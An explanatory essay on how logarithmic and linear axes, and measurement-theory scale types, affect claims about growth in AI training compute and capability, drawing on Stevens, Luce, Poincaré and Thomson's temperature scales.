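# Logarithmic and linear scales for training compute and AI capability

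## What do logarithmic and linear axes show?

Logarithmic and linear scales are two ways of spacing numbers along the axis of a chart. Each step along a linear scale adds a fixed amount, while each step along a logarithmic scale multiplies by a fixed factor. The choice matters in the study of AI progress because researchers relate training compute to capability. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, has grown by factors of thousands within a few years, while capability has no settled unit. Depending on how an author scales the two, the same record of progress can look like a straight line, a flattening curve or a steepening one.

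### The quantities

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. Developers often do not publish the figure, so others estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research institute's database of AI models, gives the usual shortcut for language models: 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) × the number of training examples × the number of passes over them. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each example, because making a prediction takes two and working out how to correct the model takes about four more. A model with one billion parameters that makes one pass over 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.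 An increase from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP is four orders of magnitude.

Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same result with less compute. Effective compute accounts for this. Epoch AI's newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by the "compute efficiency gain". If a new method needs a third of the compute that the old one needed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method counts as 3 × 10²⁴ relative to the old. The growth rate of this multiplier is quite uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months, or fell by nearly a factor of three a year. The newsletter's best guess is a factor of ten a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The multiplier may also differ between small and large models. The newsletter cites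 a comparison of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer's gain was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. A figure for effective compute is therefore hard to interpret without a reference model and a scale.

On the output side, the loss is the measure closest to the training process. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the loss is its average error in doing so, so lower is better. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) defines it as the mean cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the data. In practice, this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text. The value for a single token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model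 gave it one in a hundred. The loss therefore already contains a logarithm, whichever scale a chart uses to plot it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and a benchmark score is usually the share that a model gets right. Scores lie between 0% and 100%, but the useful range is often narrower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that random guessing earns about 25% on questions with four options, and that errors in a benchmark can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

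Because scores bunch up near 0% and 100%, statisticians often convert them to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. With natural logarithms, 27% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1, 88% becomes 2 and 95% becomes 3. The logistic curve, a symmetrical S-curve, converts log-odds back to probabilities. Log-odds have no upper limit. A rise from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 units, as much as a rise from 50% to 91%, although on a percentage axis the first is barely visible and the second fills most of the upper half.

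### Additions and multiplications

*Arithmetic vs. Logarithmic Line Charts*, a Pennsylvania Department of Health guide to charting health statistics, explains that equal distances represent equal differences on a linear axis and equal ratios on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, the gap from 1 to 2 is as wide as the gap from 2 to 3. On a logarithmic axis, it is as wide as the gap from 2 to 4 or from 4 to 8. A logarithmic axis cannot show zero or negative numbers, because repeatedly halving a positive number never brings it to zero or below.

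Three of OpenAI's language models show how much difference this makes. *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives their training compute as 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before.

On a linear axis of training compute that starts at zero and places GPT-4 at one metre, GPT-3 sits at 1.5 centimetres and GPT-2 at 0.2 millimetres. At any normal printing size, the two earlier models merge into a single mark at the origin, and a reader could reasonably conclude that nothing happened before GPT-4. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so it has to start at a positive value. If a one-metre logarithmic axis runs from GPT-2 to GPT-4, GPT-3 lands at 51 centimetres, almost exactly in the middle, because compute grew by similar factors in the two steps, 75 from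 GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 67 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (1.88 and 1.82 orders of magnitude).

The two rulers also differ in how well they fit much larger or smaller models. A model with ten times the compute of GPT-4 would need a linear ruler ten metres long, but only 27 more centimetres on the logarithmic one. The original Transformer of 2017 used about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, according to Epoch's guide. That puts it about 0.0003 millimetres from the origin of the linear ruler, but 75 centimetres to the left of GPT-2 on the logarithmic one.

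Uncertainty also looks different on the two axes. GPT-4's compute is an outside estimate based on secondhand reports, and Epoch AI cites it as an example of its "Speculative" grade, which means a 90% interval of a factor of 31 either way. On the logarithmic axis, that is about 40 centimetres on each side of the mark, and the whole interval lies to the right of GPT-3's mark. On the linear axis, GPT-4 could be anywhere between 3 centimetres and 31 metres from zero. The estimate is equally reliable in both drawings, but people who work with errors of this kind state them as factors, which a logarithmic axis shows directly.

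Gains in efficiency behave the same way. A method that triples effective compute moves every model, including GPT-2 and GPT-4, 13 centimetres to the right on the logarithmic ruler. On the linear ruler, it would move GPT-2 by 0.4 millimetres and GPT-4 by two metres. Some common statements about AI progress implicitly use a logarithmic scale. Forethought, relying on Epoch's estimates at the time, put growth in training compute at about 4 times a year and growth in efficiency at about 3 times, for a combined growth of about 12 times in effective compute, with "about 40%" of the gain due to algorithms. That percentage comes from logarithms, which turn the product of the two factors into a sum that can be split into shares. A factor of 3 is 0.48 orders of magnitude, which is 44% of the 1.08 orders of magnitude in a factor of 12.

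### Four kinds of chart

With two axes, each linear or logarithmic, there are four combinations, and on each of them a different relation comes out straight.

| Chart | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Relation that is straight | What a fixed step does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | linear | linear | linear: y = a + bx | adding to x adds to y |
| Log-y | linear | logarithmic | exponential: y = a·eᵇˣ | adding to x multiplies y |
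| Log-x | logarithmic | linear | logarithmic: y = a + b·log x | multiplying x adds to y |
| Log-log | logarithmic | logarithmic | power law: y = a·xᵇ | multiplying x multiplies y |

A chart with a logarithmic vertical axis and a linear horizontal axis is called "log-linear", and the reverse is called "linear-log". These names put the vertical axis first, although people usually name the horizontal axis first, and few people remember which is which. For this reason, Ord proposed calling the second kind a "log-x chart" in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). The first kind can likewise be called a "log-y chart".

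Charts with a logarithmic y-axis are more familiar. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is a straight line on such a chart. On linear axes, the same data look nearly flat for decades and then rise steeply. Charts with a logarithmic x-axis are rarer outside AI. OpenAI used two of them to present its model o1 in 2024, with accuracy on a mathematics contest rising in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute. Such a line means that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying compute by the same factor. On linear axes, it would be a curve that flattens.

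The "scaling laws" for loss are usually plotted on log-log charts. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that, where neither data nor compute is the limit, each doubling of a model's parameters multiplies its loss by 0.95. This is a power law, because multiplying the parameters by a given factor always multiplies the loss by a corresponding fixed factor. Many later formulas add a floor that the loss cannot go below, however much compute is used. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the loss as L = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where C is compute (or model size, or data), L∞ is the floor, and A and α are positive constants. Only the part of the loss above the floor then follows a power law, so L∞ has to be subtracted to get a straight line on log-log axes.

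Telling the four relations apart by eye requires a wide range of data. If a power law again multiplies the loss by 0.95 with each doubling, the loss after three doublings is 0.857 of its starting value. A logarithmic relation that starts at the same pace, subtracting 0.05 of the starting value per doubling, gives 0.850. Few experiments could distinguish those two values, and the data would look straight on both a log-x chart and a log-log chart. After ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, the values are 0.60 and 0.50, and on either chart one of the two relations is visibly curved.

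### Redrawing a quantity and choosing one

"Using a log scale" can refer to two different acts, and much of the disagreement about AI trends comes from confusing them.

The same data can look different on linear and logarithmic axes. The statistician Fisher (1925) showed this with the weekly weights of a baby. When he plotted the weights in ounces, the points fell close to a straight line, with a gain of about 1.66 ounces a day. When he plotted their logarithms, the line rose less and less steeply, because 1.66 ounces is nearly 1.5% of a baby's weight at 114 ounces but under 0.7% at 254. The baby's growth was steady in ounces per day but slowing in per cent per day, and both descriptions are correct. Fisher also recommended ready-made graph paper with logarithmic rulings and the actual values in the margin, so that readers can still find the weight in ounces.

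Plotting the same data on a different scale can still change what people notice. The Pennsylvania guide plots 1988 cancer rates by age on both linear and logarithmic axes. On the linear chart, men and women have similar rates until their late sixties, when men's rates become clearly higher. The logarithmic chart shows that women's rates were higher in the younger groups, a difference too small in absolute terms to see on the linear chart beside the high rates of old age. The guide nevertheless advises against using logarithmic charts for the general public, on the grounds that most people assume a point twice as high represents twice the value.

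Training compute, like weight, has a unit and a true zero. On Ord's figures, GPT-4 took about 5,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and that ratio is the same whether the axis is linear or logarithmic.

Capability has no ready-made values to plot, so someone has to choose numbers to represent it before drawing it on either kind of axis. This choice is separate from the choice between a logarithmic and a linear axis. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that claims about big leaps or accelerating progress require an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of "better", as with degrees Celsius. According to the essay, no existing measure of AI qualifies.

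Reasonable measures of capability can give very different sizes for the same improvement. Ho and colleagues used the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to fit a single capability number for each model, with a logistic (S-shaped) curve linking capability to score. GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then compared these numbers with time horizons measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that it completes half the time. Capability tracked the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). By their conversion formula, the step of 1.05 units from GPT-4 to GPT-5 corresponds to a time horizon about 48 times as long. GPT-5 is therefore about one unit better than GPT-4 or 48 times better, depending on which number is used as the measure of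 capability. The size of the unit is also a convention. Epoch has since stretched and shifted the scale for its public Epoch Capabilities Index, so that GPT-5 scores 150, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* on the index warns that other things people care about need not be linear in its units.

Plotting a measure on a logarithmic axis is easy to confuse with treating its logarithm as capability, because both can produce the same graph. Plotting METR's time horizons on a log-y chart changes only how the minutes and hours are displayed, and anyone can still read them off the axis. Saying that the logarithm of the time horizon *is* capability, so that every doubling counts as an equal advance, is a claim about what the numbers mean, and the choice of axis can't support it. The same distinction applies to benchmark scores and their log-odds. Epoch AI's newsletter labels the vertical axis of its diagrams "capabilities",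 with a note that the word is an abstraction for which a reader might substitute the Epoch index or the logarithm of the time horizon.

So compute and capability raise different questions. Compute already has a unit, so we can ask whether taking its logarithm simplifies its relations with loss and benchmark scores, and what readers overlook when a 70-fold increase in resources spans a few centimetres on a chart. For capability, we must first ask which numbers should represent it, and whether evidence can settle that choice or whether it is only a matter of convenience.

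## Which statements survive a change of scale?

A quantity can usually be measured on more than one scale. Temperature, for example, can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and a claim that is true in one and false in the other reflects the choice of scale rather than the temperature itself. Measurement theory, the study of how numbers represent things, therefore tests a claim by checking whether its truth depends on the scale. The same test works for claims about AI capability.

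### Types of scale

The classification of measurement scales still in general use comes from the psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. He was responding to a committee that the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed in 1932 to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation. After seven years its 19 members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" meant. Stevens replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how the numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry. Those changes are the scale's admissible transformations.

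| Scale | Admissible transformations | Examples | What survives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | football players' numbers | same or different |
| Ordinal | any increasing function | Mohs hardness | order |
| Interval | ax + b, with a > 0 | Celsius, calendar dates | ratios of differences |
| Logarithmic interval | ax^b, with a, b > 0 | see below | equality of ratios |
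| Ratio | ax, with a > 0 | Kelvin, mass, length | ratios of values |
| Absolute | none | counts, probabilities | the values themselves |

The 1946 paper lists four of these types. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Stevens added the logarithmic interval scale in 1959, and the name "absolute" for scales with a natural unit.

The Mohs scale numbers minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest) and records only their order, so squaring every number on it would lose no information. Diez (1997), in *A Hundred Years of Numbers*, compares a diamond with a piece of chalk that has 100 times its mass and one-tenth its hardness. With squared Mohs numbers, the chalk would have one-hundredth of the diamond's hardness. The mass ratio is 100 in grams, ounces or any other unit. Diez concludes that both statements are meaningful, but only the one about mass depends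 on the objects alone and not on our conventions.

Temperature shows the difference between interval and ratio scales. In an example from the encyclopedia article *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, yesterday was 45°F and today is 90°F, so today looks twice as warm. In Celsius the same readings are 7.2° and 32.2°, and today looks about four and a half times as warm. Neither ratio is meaningful, because the zero of each scale is arbitrary. The Kelvin scale starts from a true zero, and on it today is 9% warmer. Ratios of differences, however, are the same in Fahrenheit and Celsius. A rise from 45°F to 90°F is three times a rise from 45°F to 60°F, and it is still three times as large when the readings are converted to Celsius.

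The less familiar logarithmic interval scale allows any change of scale that replaces x with ax^b, where a and b are positive. Suppose three squares have sides of 1, 2 and 4 centimetres. One person measures them by side and another by area, which gives 1, 4 and 16. Both agree that the small-to-medium and medium-to-large steps are the same factor, but that factor is 2 for side and 4 for area. Taking logarithms turns ax^b into log a + b·log x, so the logarithm of such a scale is an ordinary interval scale.

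Stevens also gave a test for which type of scale one has. If adding a constant to every value does no harm, it is not a ratio scale. If squaring or cubing the values does no harm either, it is not even an interval scale. The answer depends on what the numbers are for. A company that uses a capability index only to pick the strongest model it can afford would make the same choice if someone cubed every score, so for that purpose the index is ordinal. But suppose three yearly models score 1, 3 and 4, and the company concludes that progress has slowed from two points a year to one. Cubing the scores gives 1, 27 and 64, which would mean progress has sped up from 26 points a year to 37.

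### The rule of meaningfulness

A claim about measured things is meaningful only if no admissible transformation of the scale changes whether it is true. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* defines a relation as meaningful if, for any two admissible ways Φ and Φ′ of numbering the same objects, it holds between Φ(x) and Φ(y) if and only if it holds between Φ′(x) and Φ′(y).

"Meaningless" is a harsh word for statements that fail this test. "The Fahrenheit reading doubled" is a good report because it names its scale. The rule forbids leaving out the scale and saying that the warmth doubled. Physicists worked this way long before Stevens. Narens and Mausfeld (1992) describe how the habit of discarding relations that depend on the choice of units grew into dimensional analysis, a method for inferring the form of a physical law from the units of its variables, and how Stevens introduced similar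 ideas into psychology.

Later theorists tried to derive Stevens's list of scale types. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, set out an approach that starts from observations that involve no numbers, such as which of two objects tips a balance. One then asks whether any numbers can mirror these observations, and how much freedom is left in choosing the numbers. For people's ages, for example, one can choose the unit (years or months) but not the zero, because everyone's age starts at birth. Narens and Luce (1986) report that, for measurement onto the real numbers, only three types of scale are rich in symmetries without being too redundant: ratio scales, interval scales, and one type between them. (The logarithmic interval scale counts as an interval scale here.) Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, explains the result as a limit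 of two free choices, roughly an origin and a unit, and points out that this limit comes from modelling the quantity as a continuum. Many more types are possible on the rational numbers.

The type of a scale also depends partly on how we choose to assign numbers. Luce (1996) notes in *The Ongoing Dialog between Empirical Science and Measurement Theory* that even for mass or length, any strictly increasing function of the usual numbers gives another valid representation. If we squared the usual numbers for mass, objects of 3 and 4 kilograms would get 9 and 16, and together they would get 49 instead of 25. We would lose no information, but we would need a rule other than addition to combine the numbers. Mass is a ratio scale once we decide that putting two objects on the same pan should correspond to adding their numbers.

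Training compute can be added across runs, so two runs of 10²⁴ FLOP use 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. There is no agreed way to combine two AI models so that their capabilities add. This doesn't by itself rule out an interval scale for capability. Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed in 1964 that when two factors jointly produce an outcome, the ordering of the outcomes can be enough to build additive scales for both factors, if it meets certain conditions.

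The most contested use of the rule is in statistics. Stevens allowed medians and percentiles on ordinal scales, but allowed means and standard deviations only on interval scales and above. Suppose one developer's three models score 1, 4 and 16 on an ordinal index, and another's score 5, 6 and 7. The first developer has the higher mean, 7 against 6. If we take the square root of every score, which an ordinal scale permits, the second developer has the higher mean, 2.44 against 2.33. The second developer has the higher median in both cases.

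Stevens himself tolerated breaches of the restriction. He wrote that most of the scales psychologists use are ordinal, and that computing means on them often "leads to fruitful results". Others rejected the restriction outright. In *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, the statistician Frederic Lord (1953) told of a team that suspected its shirt numbers were too low to have come from a fair draw. Shirt numbers are only labels, but comparing the team's mean with the mean of the whole stock is a sensible way to test that suspicion. Lord was right about this case because the question was about the numbers themselves. But a claim that one developer's models are more *capable* on average is about what the numbers represent, so the objection to using means on an ordinal scale still applies.

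### Compute and its logarithm

Training compute can be treated as a ratio scale. Besides FLOP, people state it in petaflop/s-days, the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, which comes to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Taking logarithms turns this change of unit into a shift, because log(kC) = log k + log C. With Ord's figures for OpenAI's models:

| | FLOP | log₁₀ of FLOP | petaflop/s-days | log₁₀ of petaflop/s-days |
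|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 × 10²¹ | 21.60 | 46 | 1.67 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 23.48 | 3,470 | 3.54 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 25.30 | 231,000 | 5.36 |

Converting from FLOP to petaflop/s-days lowers every base-10 logarithm of compute by 19.94. The differences between logarithms stay the same, so GPT-4 is still 3.7 orders of magnitude above GPT-2, but the ratios change. GPT-4's log compute is 17% higher than GPT-2's in FLOP and more than three times as high in petaflop/s-days. So "capability grew in proportion to log compute" has no fixed meaning without a stated unit, while "each order of magnitude added the same amount of capability" means the same thing in any unit.

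Stevens held that only ratio scales, which have a true zero, can properly undergo a logarithmic transformation. On a logarithmic axis of Celsius temperatures, the gap from 10° to 20° is as wide as the gap from 20° to 40°. In Fahrenheit, the same gaps run from 50° to 68° and from 68° to 104°, and the second is wider. A capability index whose zero is a convention has the same problem. In the benchmark study by Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, which is 66% higher. The publisher of an index might multiply both scores by 10 and add 100 for readability. They would then be 116 and 126.5, a difference of 9%, and the gap between them would look much smaller on a logarithmic axis.

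### What rescaling does to a trend

For capability, the cautious assumption is that the scale is only ordinal. Let y(t) be a capability score over time, and let f be any smooth increasing function. Someone who prefers a different measure plots z(t) = f(y(t)) instead. By the chain rule, the new slope is

z′ = f′(y)·y′

and the new curvature is

z″ = f″(y)·y′² + f′(y)·y″.

Because f′ is positive, z = f(y) rises whenever y rises, so the change of scale preserves order. It doesn't always preserve curvature. In z″ = f′(y)·y″ + f″(y)·y′², the second term comes from the curvature of f and doesn't depend on whether y is speeding up. It can outweigh the first term, so z can slow down while y speeds up, or speed up while y slows down.

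A score y that grows as t² has yearly values of 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, so each gain is larger than the last. Replacing each score by its square root, f(y) = √y, gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the acceleration disappears. Here y′ = 2t, y″ = 2, f′ = 1/(2t) and f″ = −1/(4t³), so the curvature is f″·(y′)² + f′·y″ = −1/t + 1/t = 0. Taking logarithms of the original scores instead gives 0, 1.39, 2.20, 2.77 and 3.22, and progress is slowing. With a suitable f, any steadily rising trend can take the shape of any other. On an ordinal scale, "AI progress is accelerating" is therefore true or false only relative to a chosen measure.

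Part of the claim can survive if we know something about the scale. Rizza discusses a proposal by Philippi (2021) to consider rescalings that are increasing and never bend upwards (f″ ≤ 0), a set that fits none of Stevens's types. For example, people might disagree about how much a point on a capability index is worth but agree that each further point is worth no more than the one before. If y is slowing, neither term of z″ is then positive and at least one is negative, so everyone who accepts this premise must accept that progress is slowing. If y is accelerating, they could still disagree about whether progress is accelerating. Philippi took such cases as a reason to give up the formal theory. Rizza replies that the theory can accommodate them, and that its classifications follow from assumptions a researcher is free to drop.

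Some comparisons survive any increasing rescaling of capability because they don't measure vertical distances. For example, if one developer took two years to get from GPT-3's level to GPT-4's and another took one, rescaling changes the numbers assigned to those levels but not the dates when each developer reached them. The claim that a new method matched an old result with a third of the compute also survives. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency that compare compute at equal performance therefore need only an ordinal measure of capability.

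The ratio of the slopes before and after a sudden break also survives a change of scale. Suppose y is continuous, but its slope jumps at time t₀. Rescaling y to f(y), where f is smooth, multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, f′(y(t₀)), so their ratio stays the same. If the pace doubles at the break on one smooth scale, it doubles on all of them. The sharpening of several AI trends around 2024 may be an example.

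The cancellation is exact only at the break. Suppose a score rises by one point a year until it reaches 3, and by two points a year afterwards. The table gives the pace after the break divided by the pace before it, averaged over windows of different lengths.

| Measure | Two years each side | One month each side | At the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2^y | 20 | 2.18 | 2 |
| ln y | 0.77 | 1.92 | 2 |

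With two years of data on each side of the break, the same event is a twentyfold speed-up or a slowdown, depending on the measure. The three measures agree only when the data are close to the break, and few important AI models are released in so short a period. Agreement also requires that the trend not jump in level, since a jump would give f′ different values on the two sides, and that f itself be smooth. If an index switches to harder tests at a certain level, the change in slope may come from the index rather than the models.

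Common claims about AI progress can now be sorted by the scale that each one needs:

| Claim | Scale needed for capability |
|---|---|
| "B is better than A" | ordinal |
| "B reached A's level a year later" | ordinal |
| "The pace doubled at the break" | ordinal, with smooth rescalings only |
| "Progress is accelerating", "this leap was bigger than the last" | interval |
| "Capability is growing exponentially" | logarithmic interval |
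| "B is twice as good as A", "capability doubles every year" | ratio |
| "B answers 80% of the questions correctly" | absolute |

The exponential claim needs a weaker scale than the doubling claim because raising an exponential to a power gives another exponential with a different doubling time. The claim in the last row needs the strongest scale but is the easiest to establish, since the share of correct answers comes from counting. However, that claim is only about the test, and if the 80% is used as a measure of general ability, it supports only the claims in the table that the scale for general ability allows.

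### Which laws can connect two scales?

Changes of scale might also limit which laws can connect two quantities. In *On the Possible Psychophysical Laws* (1959), Luce asked what form a law y = u(x) can take if changing the unit of x may change y only by an admissible transformation.

When x and y = u(x) are both measured on ratio scales, multiplying x by k may only multiply y by some factor K(k), so u(kx) = K(k)·u(x). Setting x to 1 gives K(k) = u(k)/u(1). If we write v for u/u(1), the condition becomes v(kx) = v(k)·v(x). The only continuous positive functions that satisfy it are powers of x, so the law must be a power law, y = ax^b.

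When y = u(x) is measured on an interval scale, changing the unit of x may shift y as well as rescale it, so u(kx) = K(k)·u(x) + c(k). If K(k) is always 1, multiplying x by a given factor always adds the same amount to y, so y is logarithmic in x, y = a·log x + b. Otherwise, y is a power law plus a constant, y = ax^b + c.

The two best-known laws of sensation fit this pattern. In 1860, Fechner treated every just noticeable difference between two stimuli as an equal step of sensation, and found that sensation rises with the logarithm of the stimulus. Stevens had listeners judge how many times as loud one tone was as another, a method meant to produce a ratio scale, and later proposed a power law. Its exponent can be above or below 1, and RIT's *Stevens' Power Law* gives perceived line length as a case where it equals 1.

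If the theorem held without exceptions, it would largely settle which axes are right for AI scaling. In the same journal, William Rozeboom (1962) objected that real laws contain constants with units of their own. Radioactive decay follows N = N₀·e^(−t/τ), an exponential relation between two ratio scales, which Luce's theorem seems to forbid. Yet the law still holds when we switch from years to centuries, because the decay time τ changes too and t/τ stays the same. Luce replied that year, accepting that such constants can cancel a change of unit and confining the theorem to laws without them.

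Luce wrote in a 1996 review that invariance under changes of unit determines the form of physical laws to a surprising degree, but only when one knows exactly which variables and constants are relevant. The idea has since been revived. In *Meaningfulness as a 'Principle of Theory Construction'*, Falmagne and Doble (2016) combine a formal version of meaningfulness with fairly weak extra conditions to derive exact laws, including Beer's law, which says that light fades exponentially as it passes through an absorbing material.

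Most trends in AI contain constants of Rozeboom's kind. A benchmark score is a share, so it is on an absolute scale. Luce's condition would then require u(kC) = u(C) for every k, so the score could not depend on compute. Scores do depend on compute, so any curve that relates the two must contain a constant in FLOP, such as the amount of compute at which a model gets half the questions right. Moore's law also contains a constant, its doubling time. Even the floor L∞ in the formula for loss, L = L∞ + A·C^(−α), determines a particular amount of compute, at which A·C^(−α) equals L∞.

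The theorem is still useful only as an account of what it means for no amount of compute to be special. Under a pure power law or a logarithmic law, a tenfold increase has the same effect at 10²⁰ FLOP as at 10²⁵. A long straight stretch on a log-log or log-x chart is evidence that there is no special amount of compute within the range of the data, although there may be one beyond it.

For capability on an interval scale, the theorem still allows both a logarithm and a power law plus a constant, which can be hard to tell apart. Each order of magnitude of compute adds 12% more capability than the one before if the power law's exponent is 0.05, 11% less if it is −0.05, and the same amount if the relationship is logarithmic. Distinguishing them requires a wide range of data and some reason to treat the capability numbers as an interval scale. Scientists have usually justified such a choice by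 saying that it makes their laws simpler.

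## Why do scientists choose the scale that makes the theory simplest?

Time measurement is the classic case of a scale chosen to keep laws simple. Poincaré pointed out in *The Measure of Time* (1898) that people cannot directly sense whether two intervals of time are equal, so they need a clock and have to decide which clock runs evenly. Physicists first treated all beats of a pendulum as equal. Because heat and air resistance disturb a pendulum, they corrected pendulum clocks against the Earth's rotation. Many astronomers then came to believe that the tides were slowing that rotation.

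Poincaré asked what it could mean to say that the Earth's rotation was slowing, if the Earth was the clock. Astronomers had two reasons for believing it. Tidal friction produces heat, and by the conservation of energy that heat must come from the Earth's motion. The Moon also seemed to be ahead of the position Newton's law predicted, which a slowing Earth would explain. So they were using the laws of mechanics to correct the clock, and in effect they defined time so that those laws would be as simple as possible. Another definition would fit the same observations but make the laws harder to state. Poincaré concluded that no way of measuring time is truer than another, and that the usual one is only more convenient.

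Measuring time on a logarithmic scale would make mechanics more complicated. A body with no force on it covers equal distances in equal times, x = vt. If we time it with a clock that reads τ = ln t, then x = v·e^τ, and the body seems to speed up exponentially although nothing pushes it. We could still do mechanics with this clock, but every equation of motion would need an extra term, and the moment we chose as t = 0 would have a special role in the laws of physics.

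In *Philosophical Foundations of Physics* (1966), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap compared the pendulum with his own pulse as a standard for measuring time. If we used his pulse, we would measure every pendulum and planet as slowing down whenever he had a fever, and the laws of physics would have to account for his health. Carnap also stressed that pendulums, springs, the rotating Earth and many other processes repeat at nearly constant rates relative to one another, while a pulse has a constant rate relative to almost nothing else. We can check this by counting how many times one process repeats during another, without first deciding which runs evenly.

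The philosopher Brian Ellis argued in the 1960s that even the way we add lengths rests on convention. We usually combine rods by laying them end to end, so two one-inch rods make two inches. In Ellis's example, which Eddon describes in *Intrinsic Explanations and Numerical Representations*, we instead join the rods at a right angle and take the distance between the free ends as their combined length. Ellis then measured each rod in "dinches", the square of its length in inches. Rods of 5 and 12 inches measure 25 and 144 dinches. Joined at a right angle, they span 13 inches, or 169 dinches, which is the sum of 25 and 144. Dinches therefore add up when rods are joined at a right angle, just as inches do when rods are laid end to end.

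Length could also be measured on a scale where putting two rods end to end multiplies their numbers. On one such scale, a rod of L inches has the number 2^L. Rods of 3 and 5 inches then have the numbers 8 and 32, and together they have 8 × 32 = 256, which is 2⁸, the number for an 8-inch rod. This scale carries the same information as inches, and the length in inches is the base-2 logarithm of the number on it. Whether a scale counts as logarithmic therefore depends partly on which numbers people were using before.

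### Thomson's two temperature scales

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed two scales of temperature, one of which is the logarithm of the other. In 1848, the best thermometers relied on the expansion of air, with equal expansions counting as equal rises in temperature. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory*, Thomson objected that such a scale depends on a particular substance. He used Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines to define one that does not. According to Carnot, heat does work by passing from a hot body to a cold one, much as water does by falling through a mill wheel, and the work that a perfect engine gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures. Thomson proposed to define the degree so that a unit of heat falling by one degree would yield the same work anywhere on the scale.

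In modern terms, this makes the 1848 scale logarithmic. Let T be temperature in kelvins. A perfect engine that takes in heat Q at temperature T₁ and gives off heat at T₂ does work

W = Q(1 − T₂/T₁)

If W/Q is the same for every one-degree step, the ratio T₂/T₁ has to be the same for every step too. Each degree then multiplies the kelvin temperature by a fixed factor. Thomson kept 0° for freezing water and 100° for boiling water, so his first scale, θ, is

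θ = 100 × (log T − log 273) / (log 373 − log 273)

Thomson himself gave this formula in a note he added to *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale Founded on Carnot's Theory* in 1881. Each one-degree increase in θ corresponds to a 0.31% increase in the temperature in kelvins.

Thomson's original figures already contained the logarithm. In 1848 he still assumed, as Carnot had, that an engine passes on all the heat it takes in, so he used the same unit of heat for each of 100 one-degree steps on the air thermometer. He estimated the work from each step and added up the results. From measurements on steam he got 135.7 kilogram-metres for the heat that warms a kilogram of water by one degree. With modern constants, the same sum is 427 × ln(373/273), or about 133. A perfect engine would deliver only about 114, because each step turns some of the heat into work and leaves less for the steps below. Thomson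 later corrected his estimates of work, but this did not change the definition of the scale.

| | Kelvins | Celsius | Thomson's 1848 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute zero | 0 | −273 | no finite value |
| Ten kelvins | 10 | −263 | −1,060 |
| Freezing water | 273 | 0 | 0 |
| Midway in kelvins | 323 | 50 | 54 |
| Boiling water | 373 | 100 | 100 |
| Top of Thomson's table | 503 | 230 | 196 |
| Surface of the Sun (roughly) | 5,800 | 5,500 | 980 |

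Between freezing and boiling, the 1848 scale never differs from Celsius by more than four degrees, but far outside that range the two differ greatly. Thomson knew that the scale had no lowest point, and remarked that −273° on the air thermometer corresponds to no finite temperature on his scale.

In 1854 Thomson defined a new scale, on which the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat a perfect engine takes in at one to the heat it gives off at the other. This is the scale we now measure in kelvins. Like his first scale, it depends on no particular substance. That had been his aim for the first scale, but any increasing function of the temperature in kelvins would also meet it, so it gave him no reason to choose one scale over the other. In the 1881 note he called the second scale "practically more convenient", because it agrees closely with air thermometers over the whole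 range that anyone had measured.

The linear scale also simplifies more of physics. At a fixed volume, the pressure of a thin gas is proportional to T, but exponential in θ. If we mix equal amounts of water at 0 °C and 100 °C, the result is very close to 50 °C, which is 54° on the 1848 scale. Energies add when we mix materials, and over wide ranges the energy of many materials is nearly proportional to T.

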